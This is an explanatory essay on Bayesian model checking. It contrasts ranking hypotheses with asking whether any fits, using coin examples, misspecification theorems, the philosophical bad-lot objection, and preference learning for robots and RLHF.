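# Which hypothesis is best, and is any of them adequate? Bayesian model checking and learning from people

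## Hypotheses, models and how Bayes' rule compares them

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities using evidence. A reasoner lists the hypotheses that might explain some data, gives each a probability, and adjusts those probabilities as data come in, using a formula called Bayes' rule. Statisticians use Bayesian inference to estimate quantities and compare theories. Philosophers study it as an account of rational belief, and engineers build it into machines that have to infer what the people around them want.

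Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given, so the highest-ranked one may still describe the data poorly. Statisticians use separate methods, called model checking, to find out whether a model fits well enough to use, and they disagree about whether these methods are part of Bayesian reasoning. Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from choices, demonstrations, corrections or ratings. The difference between ranking well and fitting well matters a good deal there, because nobody can list in advance everything a person might care about.

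### Bayes' rule on a finite list

A hypothesis, in the sense that matters here, is a claim about how the data came about, definite enough to give every possible observation a probability. Suppose a reasoner has n of them, h₁ to hₙ, and then observes some data D. The prior, P(hᵢ), is the probability the reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing D. The likelihood, P(D | hᵢ), is the probability of getting D if that hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(hᵢ | D), is the probability the reasoner should give the hypothesis once D is in. Bayes' rule gets the posterior from the other two:

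P(hᵢ | D) = P(D | hᵢ) × P(hᵢ) / ( P(D | h₁) × P(h₁) + … + P(D | hₙ) × P(hₙ) )

The numerator is large when the hypothesis was plausible beforehand and makes the data likely. The denominator adds up the same product of prior and likelihood for every hypothesis on the list and no others, so the posteriors always sum to 1. This form of the theorem requires that the hypotheses exclude one another and that the reasoner give probability 1 to the claim that one of them is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states. Anyone who applies the formula has therefore ruled out every other hypothesis, at least for the calculation.

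The same entry gives the example of a reasoner who is certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose the reasoner gives each hypothesis a prior of 0.5, and the coin lands heads. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The denominator is their sum, 0.5, so the posteriors are 0.4 and 0.6, a small shift towards the second hypothesis.

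If the coin lands heads ten times in a row, the same arithmetic gives the second hypothesis a posterior of about 98%. Yet even if the chance of heads is 0.6, ten heads in ten tosses has a probability of only about 1 in 165, and most people watching would want to check whether the coin has two heads. This reasoner can't conclude that it does, because it gave that hypothesis a prior of zero. A two-headed coin makes ten heads certain, but its numerator is 1 × 0 = 0, and it will still be zero after a thousand heads. If the reasoner had given the two-headed coin a prior of 1% and split the rest evenly between the other two hypotheses, ten heads would have raised its posterior to about 77%.

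The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which the reasoner gives some prior probability, and updating can only favour members of that set. The hypotheses often form a continuum, such as every chance of heads from 0 to 1, and the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule then becomes an integral. Any single value has probability zero because a point has no width, but the posterior can still concentrate around it, provided the prior gives some probability to every range containing it. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, conclude more generally that a purely Bayesian reasoner can come to know the truth only if it already partly believes it.

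### Parameter values and whole models

In the coin example, each hypothesis is a value of one number, the chance of heads. Statisticians call such a number a parameter. A model consists of a hypothesis space, a prior over it, and a rule that gives the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi insist that the prior is part of the model, an assumption that can be tested like the others.

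Basketball illustrates the difference between the two levels. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) examines the old belief that players have good days and bad days. Kass had collected Larry Bird's shooting percentages from 44 games of the 1986–87 season, which ranged from 21% to 92% and averaged 53.5%. One model gives every shot Bird took that season the same unknown chance of success. "About 53.5%" is a parameter value within that model. A rival model lets the chance change from game to game. No value of the season-long chance turns the first model into the second, so estimating that chance more precisely does not show whether it was right to assume a single chance.

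The same-coin model fitted Bird's numbers fairly well. Kass could not tell whether the model was true or 44 games were too few to show that it was false, so he brought in the rival model. Bayes' rule can compare whole models in the same way as it compares hypotheses. The likelihood of a model is the average of the likelihoods of its parameter values, weighted by their prior probabilities, and the denominator again sums over only the listed models.

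The Bayes factor of one model against another is the probability of the data under the first divided by their probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds between the two models by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

A Bayes factor is a ratio, so it can be large even when both hypotheses give the data a low probability. Kass and Raftery class a Bayes factor between 20 and 150 as strong evidence. Ten heads in a row give a Bayes factor of about 58 in favour of a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads over one with a 0.4 probability. By their scale, that is strong evidence for the 0.6 coin, even though it would not be sensible to settle for that hypothesis after seeing those tosses.

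A model is misspecified when no hypothesis in it matches the process that produced the data. The coin reasoner's model is misspecified if the coin has two heads. Misspecification is normal in applied work. Gelman and Shalizi write that social scientists generally agree that every model they use is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. Some of these models are still adequate, meaning they are close enough to the truth to rely on in the respects that matter for a stated purpose.

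### A person, a robot arm and a cup

A robot arm is carrying a cup to a table. It holds the cup too high for the person standing next to it to be comfortable, so she pushes the arm down. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this situation with a real arm and real people. They wanted the robot to treat the push as information about how she would like the job done, so that it would carry the cup lower the rest of the way without a second push.

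The robot can use Bayes' rule to infer what the person wants, with her push as the data and candidate reward functions as the hypotheses. A reward function gives each outcome a numerical score that represents what the person wants. (Roboticists often use a cost function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The robot in this work has a short list of features of a movement, such as the cup's distance from the table and its tilt, and each hypothesis is a set of weights for how much each feature counts. A downward push is more likely if the person cares about height above the table than if she cares only about tilt, so the push raises the posterior probability of weights that put more emphasis on height.

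Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on control systems and credits Ng and Russell with bringing it into AI in 2000. The behaviour may be a demonstration, where the person performs the whole task, or a correction like the push, where she changes one aspect of what the robot is already doing.

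To compute a likelihood, the robot also needs a rule that links what people want to what they do. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) call that assumption unreasonably strong in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. It would make the true hypothesis give probability zero to every push except the perfect one, so a single clumsy push would reduce the probability of the true hypothesis to zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

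### How people choose: the Boltzmann rule and the Bradley–Terry model

The usual remedy is to assume that people tend to choose well but make mistakes, and that expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The Boltzmann choice rule turns this into a formula. For a person choosing an option c from a set of options,

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / ( sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options )

The non-negative number β measures how reliably the person chooses options with high reward. At β = 0, every term equals 1, so all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the option with the highest reward approaches 1. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5.

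β also governs how much the robot learns from a push. With β at zero, every hypothesis gives every push the same probability, the likelihoods cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the posterior is just the prior. With β very high, the robot takes each wobble of the hand as a deliberate statement of what the person wants. The second error is the one to fear, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, which reports that setting β too high does particular harm to the inferred reward.

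*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues for this formula over others that rise with reward, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a satisfactory result instead of searching for the best. Suppose we know only that a person's choices reach some satisfactory average reward. Many probability distributions over the options would fit. The one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumption about her, is the Boltzmann distribution, and each satisfactory average reward corresponds to exactly one β. This argument supports the rule as a modest default when little else is known, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

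With only two options on offer and β set to 1, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. If A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / ( exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))) )

In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of preferring A to B equals s(A) − s(B), the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change these odds. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes uses ranging from sports rankings to the training of language models. In language model training, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward function whose score differences best account for their choices. This is a central step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

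β has a catch. It enters the formula only as a multiplier of the reward, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can produce exactly the same choices. For this reason, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, nobody can estimate β from choices alone without some known reward to calibrate against. The common practice is to fix it, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decision-making.

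There are alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions random-utility models, in which a random disturbance shifts the value of each option and the person chooses the option with the highest resulting value. The difference is partly one of description, since disturbances that follow a Gumbel distribution give exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Two questions

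Either rule can be part of a misspecified model. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score and predicts that people will usually prefer the option with the higher score. Suppose someone usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which is impossible. No hypothesis in the model matches this person, but a fitting program will still return a best set of scores.

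The robot arm can fail in the same way for a more ordinary reason. Suppose the person pushes the arm because it is too close to her body, but the robot's features don't include distance from people. Her push also happens to change the cup's height above the table, which is one of its features. Bobu and colleagues describe how the robot then infers that she wants the cup closer to the table and moves it there. This can happen without any mistake in the arithmetic, because the hypothesis about the table explained her push better than any other hypothesis the robot had.

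That 2018 paper traces the failure to methods that treat a person's input as evidence about *which* hypothesis is correct, without considering whether *any* hypothesis is. It is easy to confuse the question of which hypothesis on the list is best with the question of whether any of them is good enough.

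## Choosing the best hypothesis and asking whether any is good enough

Suppose a reasoner is sure that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.5 or 0.7, and thinks the two equally likely. The coin then lands heads 90 times in 100 tosses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The posterior odds are 1.4⁹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰, or about 86 billion to 1, so the reasoner is now almost certain that the chance is 0.7.

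Yet a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads should land heads about 70 times in 100 tosses, and the probability that it lands heads 90 times or more is about 1.6 in a million. The 0.7 hypothesis is the best one considered only because a fair coin is even less likely to land heads that often, with a probability of about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. A chance of 0.9, which the reasoner never considered, makes the same tosses about 110,000 times as probable as 0.7 does.

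Now suppose a different coin lands heads 213 times in 304 tosses. The same arithmetic gives odds of about 8.7 × 10¹⁰ to 1 in favour of 0.7, almost the same as before. This time 0.7 fits almost perfectly, since it predicts 212.8 heads. Someone who saw only the two posteriors could not tell which coin 0.7 describes well and which it describes terribly.

### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument behind the example runs as follows.

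1. The posterior probabilities sum to 1 over the hypotheses on the list.
2. Multiplying every likelihood by the same number leaves every posterior unchanged.
3. Whether the data are surprising under all the hypotheses depends on how probable each one makes them in absolute terms.
4. So the posterior probabilities cannot report whether the data are surprising under all the hypotheses.

Bayes' rule guarantees that the posteriors of the hypotheses on the reasoner's list sum to 1. If the list contains only the fair coin, that hypothesis has a posterior of 1 after 90 heads, and it would still have a posterior of 1 after 100. Adding "none of the above" to the list creates a catch-all hypothesis, but somebody then has to supply its likelihood, and the posteriors will still sum to 1 over the longer list.

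The claim about multiplying likelihoods follows from simple algebra. If every likelihood doubles, the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule both double, and the factor of 2 cancels. Real observations rarely change every likelihood by the same factor, but they do when the data have a feature that no hypothesis accounts for. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 times in a row and then tails 30 times in a row. Anyone watching would suspect that something changed after the seventieth toss. But under both of the reasoner's hypotheses, the tosses are independent with a fixed chance of heads, so every ordering of 70 heads and 30 tails has the same probability. The order therefore contributes the same factor to both likelihoods, and the posterior is the same as if the tails had been scattered throughout.

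The premise about absolute probability needs correcting, because a low likelihood is not in itself surprising. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is very improbable. If the chance of heads is 0.7, a particular sequence with 90 heads is also about 23 million times more probable than a particular sequence with 70, because each head is more probable than each tail. We should still expect about 70 heads, because far more sequences have about 70 heads than have 90. To say that 90 heads is surprising, we have to choose a feature of the data, here the number of heads, and calculate how often the hypothesis would produce a value at least that extreme.

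The argument still holds with this correction. The 100 tosses and the 304 tosses give almost the same posterior, but a result as extreme as the one observed is very improbable for one coin and unremarkable for the other. No formula that takes only the posterior as input could recover that difference.

Bayes' rule does use absolute probabilities, including the denominator, which is the probability of the data under the whole model. But because the rule divides by the denominator, the posterior doesn't show how large it was. A statistician who looks at the denominator separately and asks whether it is too low has started to check the model.

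People who disagree about much else accept this conclusion. Gelman and Shalizi describe a "Bayesian principal-agent problem", borrowing the economists' term for the difficulty of getting one party to act in another's interests. The agent is an imaginary reasoner, nowadays often a piece of software, that learns only by applying Bayes' rule and is certain that some hypothesis on its list is exactly true. The principal is the scientist who uses the agent and has no such certainty. Kruschke (2013), replying to them in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, rejects their view that model checking lies outside Bayesian reasoning, but agrees that the posterior shows only which of the available values are less bad than the others.

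### What more data does

More tosses would not solve this problem, because they can increase both the reasoner's confidence in 0.7 and the evidence against it. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.9, and it lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. The odds for 0.7 over 0.5 rise to about 10¹⁰⁹ to 1, while the probability of 900 or more heads under 0.7 falls below 1 in 10⁵¹.

To see where the posterior ends up, one needs a measure of how far each hypothesis is from the truth. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-probability that a hypothesis loses, per observation, against the process that really produces the data. If q is the true distribution and p is the one the hypothesis gives, then

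divergence of p from q = the expected value, under q, of log( q(x) / p(x) )

It is zero when p matches q and positive otherwise. (The 2011 preprint by Gelman and Shalizi prints this ratio upside down, which would make the best hypothesis look like the worst.) For a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.9, the divergence of the 0.7 hypothesis, using natural logarithms, is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

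and the same sum for the fair coin comes to about 0.368. The logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses is a total with one term for each toss. By the law of large numbers, the average term settles down to the difference between the two divergences, which is 0.252. So each toss multiplies the odds for 0.7 by about e^0.252, or 1.29, on average. A hundred such factors give the 8.6 × 10¹⁰ of the original example.

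For any finite list and independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, provided there is only one. For infinite lists, Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior is eventually confined to the set of hypotheses closest to the truth in the Kullback–Leibler sense. He called this set the asymptotic carrier, and it may contain more than one hypothesis.

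Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to hypothesis spaces too rich for any finite set of parameters to describe. They required the prior to put enough probability near the closest hypothesis and limited the complexity of the hypothesis space. The usual requirement, that the prior give some probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood, is not enough on its own. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

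Those results assume independent observations. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, dropped that assumption. One of his examples is a process that produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, which predict the next digit from a fixed number of previous digits. For any chain, a run of 1s can exceed that number, and the digits the chain uses then don't determine whether the run's length so far is odd or even. Every hypothesis is therefore false, though some are arbitrarily close to the truth. Shalizi proved that the posterior still concentrates where the divergence per observation is smallest, under conditions that involve the prior and the true process together. An analyst who doesn't know the true process can't confirm those conditions by inspecting the prior.

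Shalizi's theorem also implies that, in the long run, the posterior density at a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence minus the smallest divergence among the hypotheses. Adding the same amount to every divergence leaves this rate unchanged, so the posterior concentrates on the best hypothesis just as fast whether that hypothesis is nearly right or badly wrong. This is the long-run form of the cancelling factor. More data doesn't reduce the divergence itself, which in the coin example stays at 0.116 for the 0.7 hypothesis whether there are ten tosses or ten million.

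Gelman and Shalizi cite Doob's 1949 theorem that a Bayesian reasoner's posterior will concentrate on the truth with probability 1. That probability is the reasoner's own prior probability, and the theorem requires the truth to be in the hypothesis space. A reasoner whose hypothesis space leaves out the truth still thinks the theorem applies, and gives probability zero to the data that would prove otherwise.

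How much harm this does depends on what the reasoner wants to know. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a blog post by Shalizi, gives a simple case. Half the data come from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, each with a variance of 1. The reasoner assumes a single bell curve with an unknown centre and a variance of 1. As data accumulate, the posterior settles on the correct average of 0, but the reasoner remains certain that the variance is 1 when it is actually 2. The model therefore estimates the average well but predicts the frequency of extreme values poorly, and the posterior is equally concentrated whichever of these the reasoner wants to know.

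Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that in regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on another, a Bayesian can wrongly assume that the errors follow a bell curve and still recover the right relationship under suitable conditions. But in classification, where the task is to sort items into categories, Grünwald and Langford constructed cases in which predictions from the full posterior never reach the lowest error rate that a classifier on the list could achieve, however much data arrives. The closest hypothesis in the Kullback–Leibler sense is the one that gives the data the highest probability in the long run, which may have little to do with how well it performs the task it is needed for.

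### When two wrong hypotheses tie

So far we have assumed that one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the rest. If two are tied for closest, the posterior may never settle on either one.

Suppose a reasoner believes that a fair coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Both hypotheses have the same divergence from the truth, about 0.144. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.75 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. If heads lead by 10, the odds for 0.75 are 3¹⁰ (59,049) to 1, and if tails lead by 10, the odds for 0.25 are the same.

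The lead is a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability at each toss. It returns to zero infinitely often, so the favoured hypothesis keeps changing. But its typical distance from zero grows like the square root of the number of tosses, and it is close to zero less and less often. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 is ordinary and gives odds of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. The probability that both hypotheses still have a posterior of at least 5% by then is only about 2.4%.

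Suppose heads have that lead of 100, so the coin has landed heads 5,050 times. The reasoner is virtually certain that the chance of heads is 0.75. But that hypothesis predicts 7,500 heads, and the actual number is about 57 standard deviations lower.

The reasoner predicted better before seeing any data. With each hypothesis at 50%, the predicted chance of heads on the first toss was 0.5, halfway between 0.25 and 0.75, which is correct. Updating then moves the prediction close to one of those two wrong values. Shalizi's blog post gives a version with bell curves in which the initial prediction exactly matches the true distribution of each observation and learning makes it worse.

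The hypotheses don't have to be as far apart as 0.25 and 0.75 for this to happen. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, works through a fair coin with hypotheses of 0.45 and 0.55. After N tosses, the difference between the two hypotheses' average log-likelihoods is a chance fluctuation of around 1/√N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. But Bayes' rule uses the difference between the total log-likelihoods, which is N times larger and so grows like √N. The reasoner therefore ends up nearly certain of one hypothesis or the other, and which one is a matter of chance. Giordano points out that we can't simply remove the multiplication by N, because it also allows Bayes' rule to pick out the better of two models when one is only very slightly closer to the truth.

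Kleijn and van der Vaart call their own example of an exact tie "somewhat artificial". In it, the true distribution is a bell curve centred on 0, but the list contains only bell curves centred at −1 or below and at +1 or above. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, say two models are unlikely to fit exactly equally well, but they show that a near-tie is enough to cause trouble in a sample of ordinary size. If the better model's advantage is small compared with the chance fluctuations, the worse model can get a posterior near 1 almost half the time. They trace the interest in this problem to biologists who had seen the posterior behave this way when reconstructing evolutionary trees, and they cite further cases from neuroscience and economics.

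Huggins and Miller propose a remedy called BayesBag. The analyst resamples the original data with replacement to create many new data sets, computes the posterior for each, and averages the posteriors. When two models are exactly tied and the resampled data sets are suitably smaller than the original, the averaged posterior probability of each model approaches one half, so the result no longer varies widely from sample to sample. BayesBag makes the ranking steadier, but the averaged probabilities still sum to 1 over the same two models. In the fair-coin example, a 50–50 result would still give the true chance of heads a probability of zero.

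### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have raised the same problem about inference to the best explanation. Much everyday and scientific reasoning seems to work this way. People think of several hypotheses that would explain the evidence, decide which explains it best, and conclude that it is true. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that the available hypotheses may all be false, in which case the best of them is only the best of a bad lot. Being good at picking the best explanation gives people no reason to believe that the true one was among those they considered.

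In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén sets out and rejects two replies by Peter Lipton, the best-known defender of inference to the best explanation. Lipton's first reply is that one can always compare a hypothesis with its negation. One of the two must be true, so the pair can't be a bad lot.

Dellsén tests this on a break-in. You come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables missing. The hypothesis that a burglar did it explains all of this, and its negation, that no burglar did it, explains none of it, so the burglar hypothesis is the better explanation. But the hypothesis that your flatmate staged a burglary is better than its negation in the same way, and the two hypotheses can't both be right. A Bayesian who tried Lipton's comparison would have a similar problem, because nobody knows how probable the mess is given only that no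 burglar caused it.

Lipton anticipated the difficulty and suggested making the comparison indirectly. If some rival explains the evidence better than the burglar hypothesis does, then "no burglar" should rank above "burglar", because the rival entails "no burglar". If some more detailed version of the burglar hypothesis explains the evidence better than "no burglar" does, then "burglar" should rank above "no burglar". Dellsén objects to both steps. The first counts only against a hypothesis that has already lost to a rival, and leaves open whether the rival is any good. The second requires comparing "a burglar broke in at three o'clock" with "no burglar broke in", which is no easier than comparing "burglar" with "no burglar".

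Lipton also replies that the objection undermines itself. Van Fraassen grants, at least for the sake of argument, that people can tell which of their hypotheses is best, and Lipton argues that anyone who can do that must also generally tend to think of the true one. Whether or not that is true of scientists, it isn't true of someone using Bayes' rule. The reasoner who saw 90 heads correctly ranked 0.7 above 0.5 without having thought of 0.9.

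Dellsén also discusses a reply from Jonah Schupbach, who says the objection faults a form of inference for failing to do something it isn't meant to do. A good form of inference preserves the quality of what goes into it, and it isn't at fault if somebody supplies only false hypotheses. The same defence seems right for Bayes' rule, since the coin examples involved no mistake in applying it, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to act on the result.

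Other philosophers accept the objection and amend the inference, often by requiring the winning explanation to be good enough as well as best. Dellsén argues in *Explanatory Consolidation* that nobody has said satisfactorily what "good enough" means. The obvious proposal, a minimum score for simplicity, scope and the other things that make an explanation good, is hard to apply because people can usually judge these only by comparison. They can easily see that a sun-centred solar system needs fewer ellipses than an earth-centred one, but would struggle to say how simple either is on a scale that also covers theories of disease.

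Statisticians can check how well a hypothesis fits without having a rival in mind, because a statistical hypothesis gives every possible result a probability. For example, the probability of 1.6 in a million for 90 or more heads comes from the 0.7 hypothesis alone. Statisticians must still judge which feature of the data to check and how small a probability is too small.

Dellsén proposes a process instead of a score. An explanation becomes good enough as evidence accumulates and people try and fail to find a better one, which gradually makes it more plausible that no better one exists. His example is the germ theory of disease, which scientists came to accept as it became clear that it explained fermentation, cholera and much else better than any competitor.

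This is a sensible account of how confidence grows in science, but it depends heavily on how hard people have looked for other hypotheses, which the posterior doesn't reflect. A hypothesis can have a posterior of 99.9% whether the list of hypotheses took fifty years or five minutes to compile.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, builds the requirement into the rule. In his version, people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations. Such inferences can therefore happen only fairly late in an inquiry, and he claims that bad lots then do not arise. The drawback is that the rule can't be used at the beginning of an inquiry. The coin reasoner would not have been allowed to infer anything from a list of two, since 0.9 was as easily available as 0.7.

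## What it means for a model to be adequate

Dellsén complained that nobody has satisfactorily defined "good enough" for an explanation. For a statistical model, it can mean at least four things: that the model is true, that it is closer to the truth than the other candidates, that it predicts accurately, or that it suits its user's purpose.

Suppose the owner of an ice-cream shop predicts each day's sales from the temperature. Her model is false, because sales also depend on school holidays and on whether the shop next door is open. It may still be closer to the truth than the other model she considered, if that one assumed the same sales every day. That doesn't make it accurate, but she can measure its accuracy by comparing its predictions with actual sales. If they are usually within 5%, the model is good enough for ordering stock. But its accuracy at the present price doesn't help her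 predict what would happen if she raised her prices, because the model leaves out price.

A useful model doesn't have to be accurate either. If this one always overestimated sales by ten tubs, she could subtract ten from every order.

### Fit for a purpose

The statistician George Box remarked that all models are wrong but some are useful. Gelman and Shalizi say they follow him in both method and philosophy. The remark doesn't explain what makes a wrong model useful. The philosopher Ronald Giere's answer was that a model should resemble the thing it represents in particular respects and to particular degrees. Somebody still has to choose those respects and degrees, and the choice depends on what the model is for.

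Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, defines a model's adequacy relative to a purpose. A model is adequate on a single occasion if using it then achieves the goal, and adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the goal. One of her examples is a computer model of hurricane storm surges. A lucky forecast would make the model adequate on one occasion, but forecasters need a model that reliably predicts whether the water will pass a dangerous level at particular places in the next 48 hours.

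On Parker's account, adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model matches its target. Very accurate equations can explain nothing to people who find them too complicated to follow. An otherwise harmless simplification can ruin a forecast by magnifying errors in the initial measurements. Similarly, the robot arm's model, which left out distance from people, might be adequate when the arm works alone but not when someone is standing next to it.

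A model can also be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

One objection is that this standard is too demanding. It is often unclear, for instance, whether a climate model can predict long-term changes to within a stated margin. Joel Katzav proposes asking instead whether a model's results are real possibilities, roughly outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that a model's adequacy for it is easier to assess. That seems right, though anyone who needed the prediction still won't know whether the model can provide it. Parker accepts in *Model Evaluation* that we sometimes can't reach a confident verdict,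 because observations are limited, models are opaque and their parts are hard to assess separately.

The standard also requires someone to know the purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that the standard can fail for data models when one group generates the data and another uses them.

### Whether the true model is on the list

Which of the four meanings applies depends partly on what the analyst knows about the true model. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three cases, which *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan, 2024) summarises.

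In the M-closed case, the true model is on the list. For example, someone draws a coin from a bag that holds only two kinds, and you know the chance of heads for each kind. It makes sense to ask which hypothesis is true, and the posterior gives the probability of each one.

In the M-complete case, a true model exists but the analyst can't use it directly. For example, an engineer might trust a detailed simulation of a bridge, but the simulation takes a week to run and she needs a formula that gives an answer in a second. She knows that every candidate formula is false, but she can run the simulation for a few cases to find out which formula comes closest to it and how large the remaining error is.

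In the M-open case, nobody can write down the true model. This is true of most models of human behaviour. The analyst can compare the candidates only with data, so it makes sense to ask how well each one predicts new observations and whether that is good enough for the job. If the analyst already knows that a hypothesis is false, a posterior of 95% can't mean that it is 95% likely to be true.

Analysts don't always follow this division in practice. Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of several models, weighting each by its posterior probability. Nold and colleagues point out that this method assumes the M-closed case, whether or not the analyst believes it. For the M-open case they recommend stacking, which chooses the weights so that the combined prediction does best on observations left out of the fitting.

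When the fair coin landed heads 5,050 times in 10,000, Bayes' rule put almost all the weight on a 0.75 chance of heads. Stacking, with weights that sum to 1, would give the 0.75 hypothesis a weight of 0.51 and the 0.25 hypothesis a weight of 0.49, for a combined prediction of 0.505. But stacking weights are also relative, so even the best combination of the hypotheses on a list can predict poorly. Nold and colleagues therefore also simulate data from the fitted models and compare the simulations with the real data.

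### Why every model fails with enough data

Gelman and Shalizi claim that an analyst with enough data could reject any model in social science. This follows from the way chance errors shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a coin's real chance of heads is 0.501, but the chance in the model is 0.5. In N tosses, the proportion of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√N, while the model's error stays at 0.001. After 10,000 tosses, that error is a fifth of a standard deviation, far too small to notice. After a million it is two standard deviations, about the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and after 100 million it is twenty. The same happens to any model that is even slightly wrong about the feature being tested.

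A referee who tosses this coin before a match can ignore the error, but someone who accepts a £1 bet on heads at even odds for each of those 100 million tosses should expect to lose about £200,000.

With a small sample, by contrast, a test can fail to reject a model that is badly wrong. If a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, the most likely result of ten tosses is seven heads. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in ten tosses 17% of the time, so a test would probably not reject the fair-coin model. Whether a test rejects a model therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the error. To decide whether to use the model, we need to know the size and kind of its error.

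Gelman and Shalizi illustrate this with Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States. The first model let states differ in how Republican they were but gave income the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed this was wrong. When the researchers let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted similar estimates for separate ethnic groups, but the improved model did not fit well enough for that, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

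### The closest model can give the wrong answer

The closest hypothesis on a list can be right about one quantity and wrong about another, as in the bell-curve example in the previous section. The quantity it gets wrong may be the one someone needs for a decision.

This loan example is adapted from a small numerical case in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021). A lender makes offers with a low interest rate, a short term, both or neither, and all four types are equally common. No customers accept an offer with neither feature, 10% accept one with only a short term, 90% accept one with only a low rate, and all accept one with both.

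The lender's model assumes that each feature adds the same amount, b, to the chance of acceptance. Setting b to 0.5 minimises the squared error and also maximises the likelihood. b can't exceed 0.5, because the chance of accepting an offer with both features would then exceed 1.

With b at 0.5, the model correctly predicts that half of all offers will succeed. It also implies that cutting the interest rate and shortening the term would each raise the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points, when the real figures are 90 and 10. More data would only make the lender more certain that b is 0.5. The model is adequate for forecasting how many loans the lender will make on this mix of offers, but not for deciding which offers to improve.

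### Measuring how much a model explains

The lender could not have detected the problem from the size of the model's error. If a low rate and a short term really did add 50 points each, the model would be exactly right, but its average squared error would still be 0.125, because half the offers have only one feature and customers accept those at random. In the original version, where the model is badly wrong, the average squared error is also 0.125, but there a better model could have reduced it to 0.045.

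Fudenberg and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of this, which they call completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best attainable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The best attainable error is the error of the best possible predictions from the same information. If the baseline error is 100, the best attainable error is 60 and the model's error is 64, the model removes 36 of the 40 units that any model could remove, so it is 90% complete. For the lender, a naive rule that gives every offer a 50% chance has an error of 0.25. Against that baseline, the model is 100% complete in the version where it is right and about 61% complete in the version where it is wrong.

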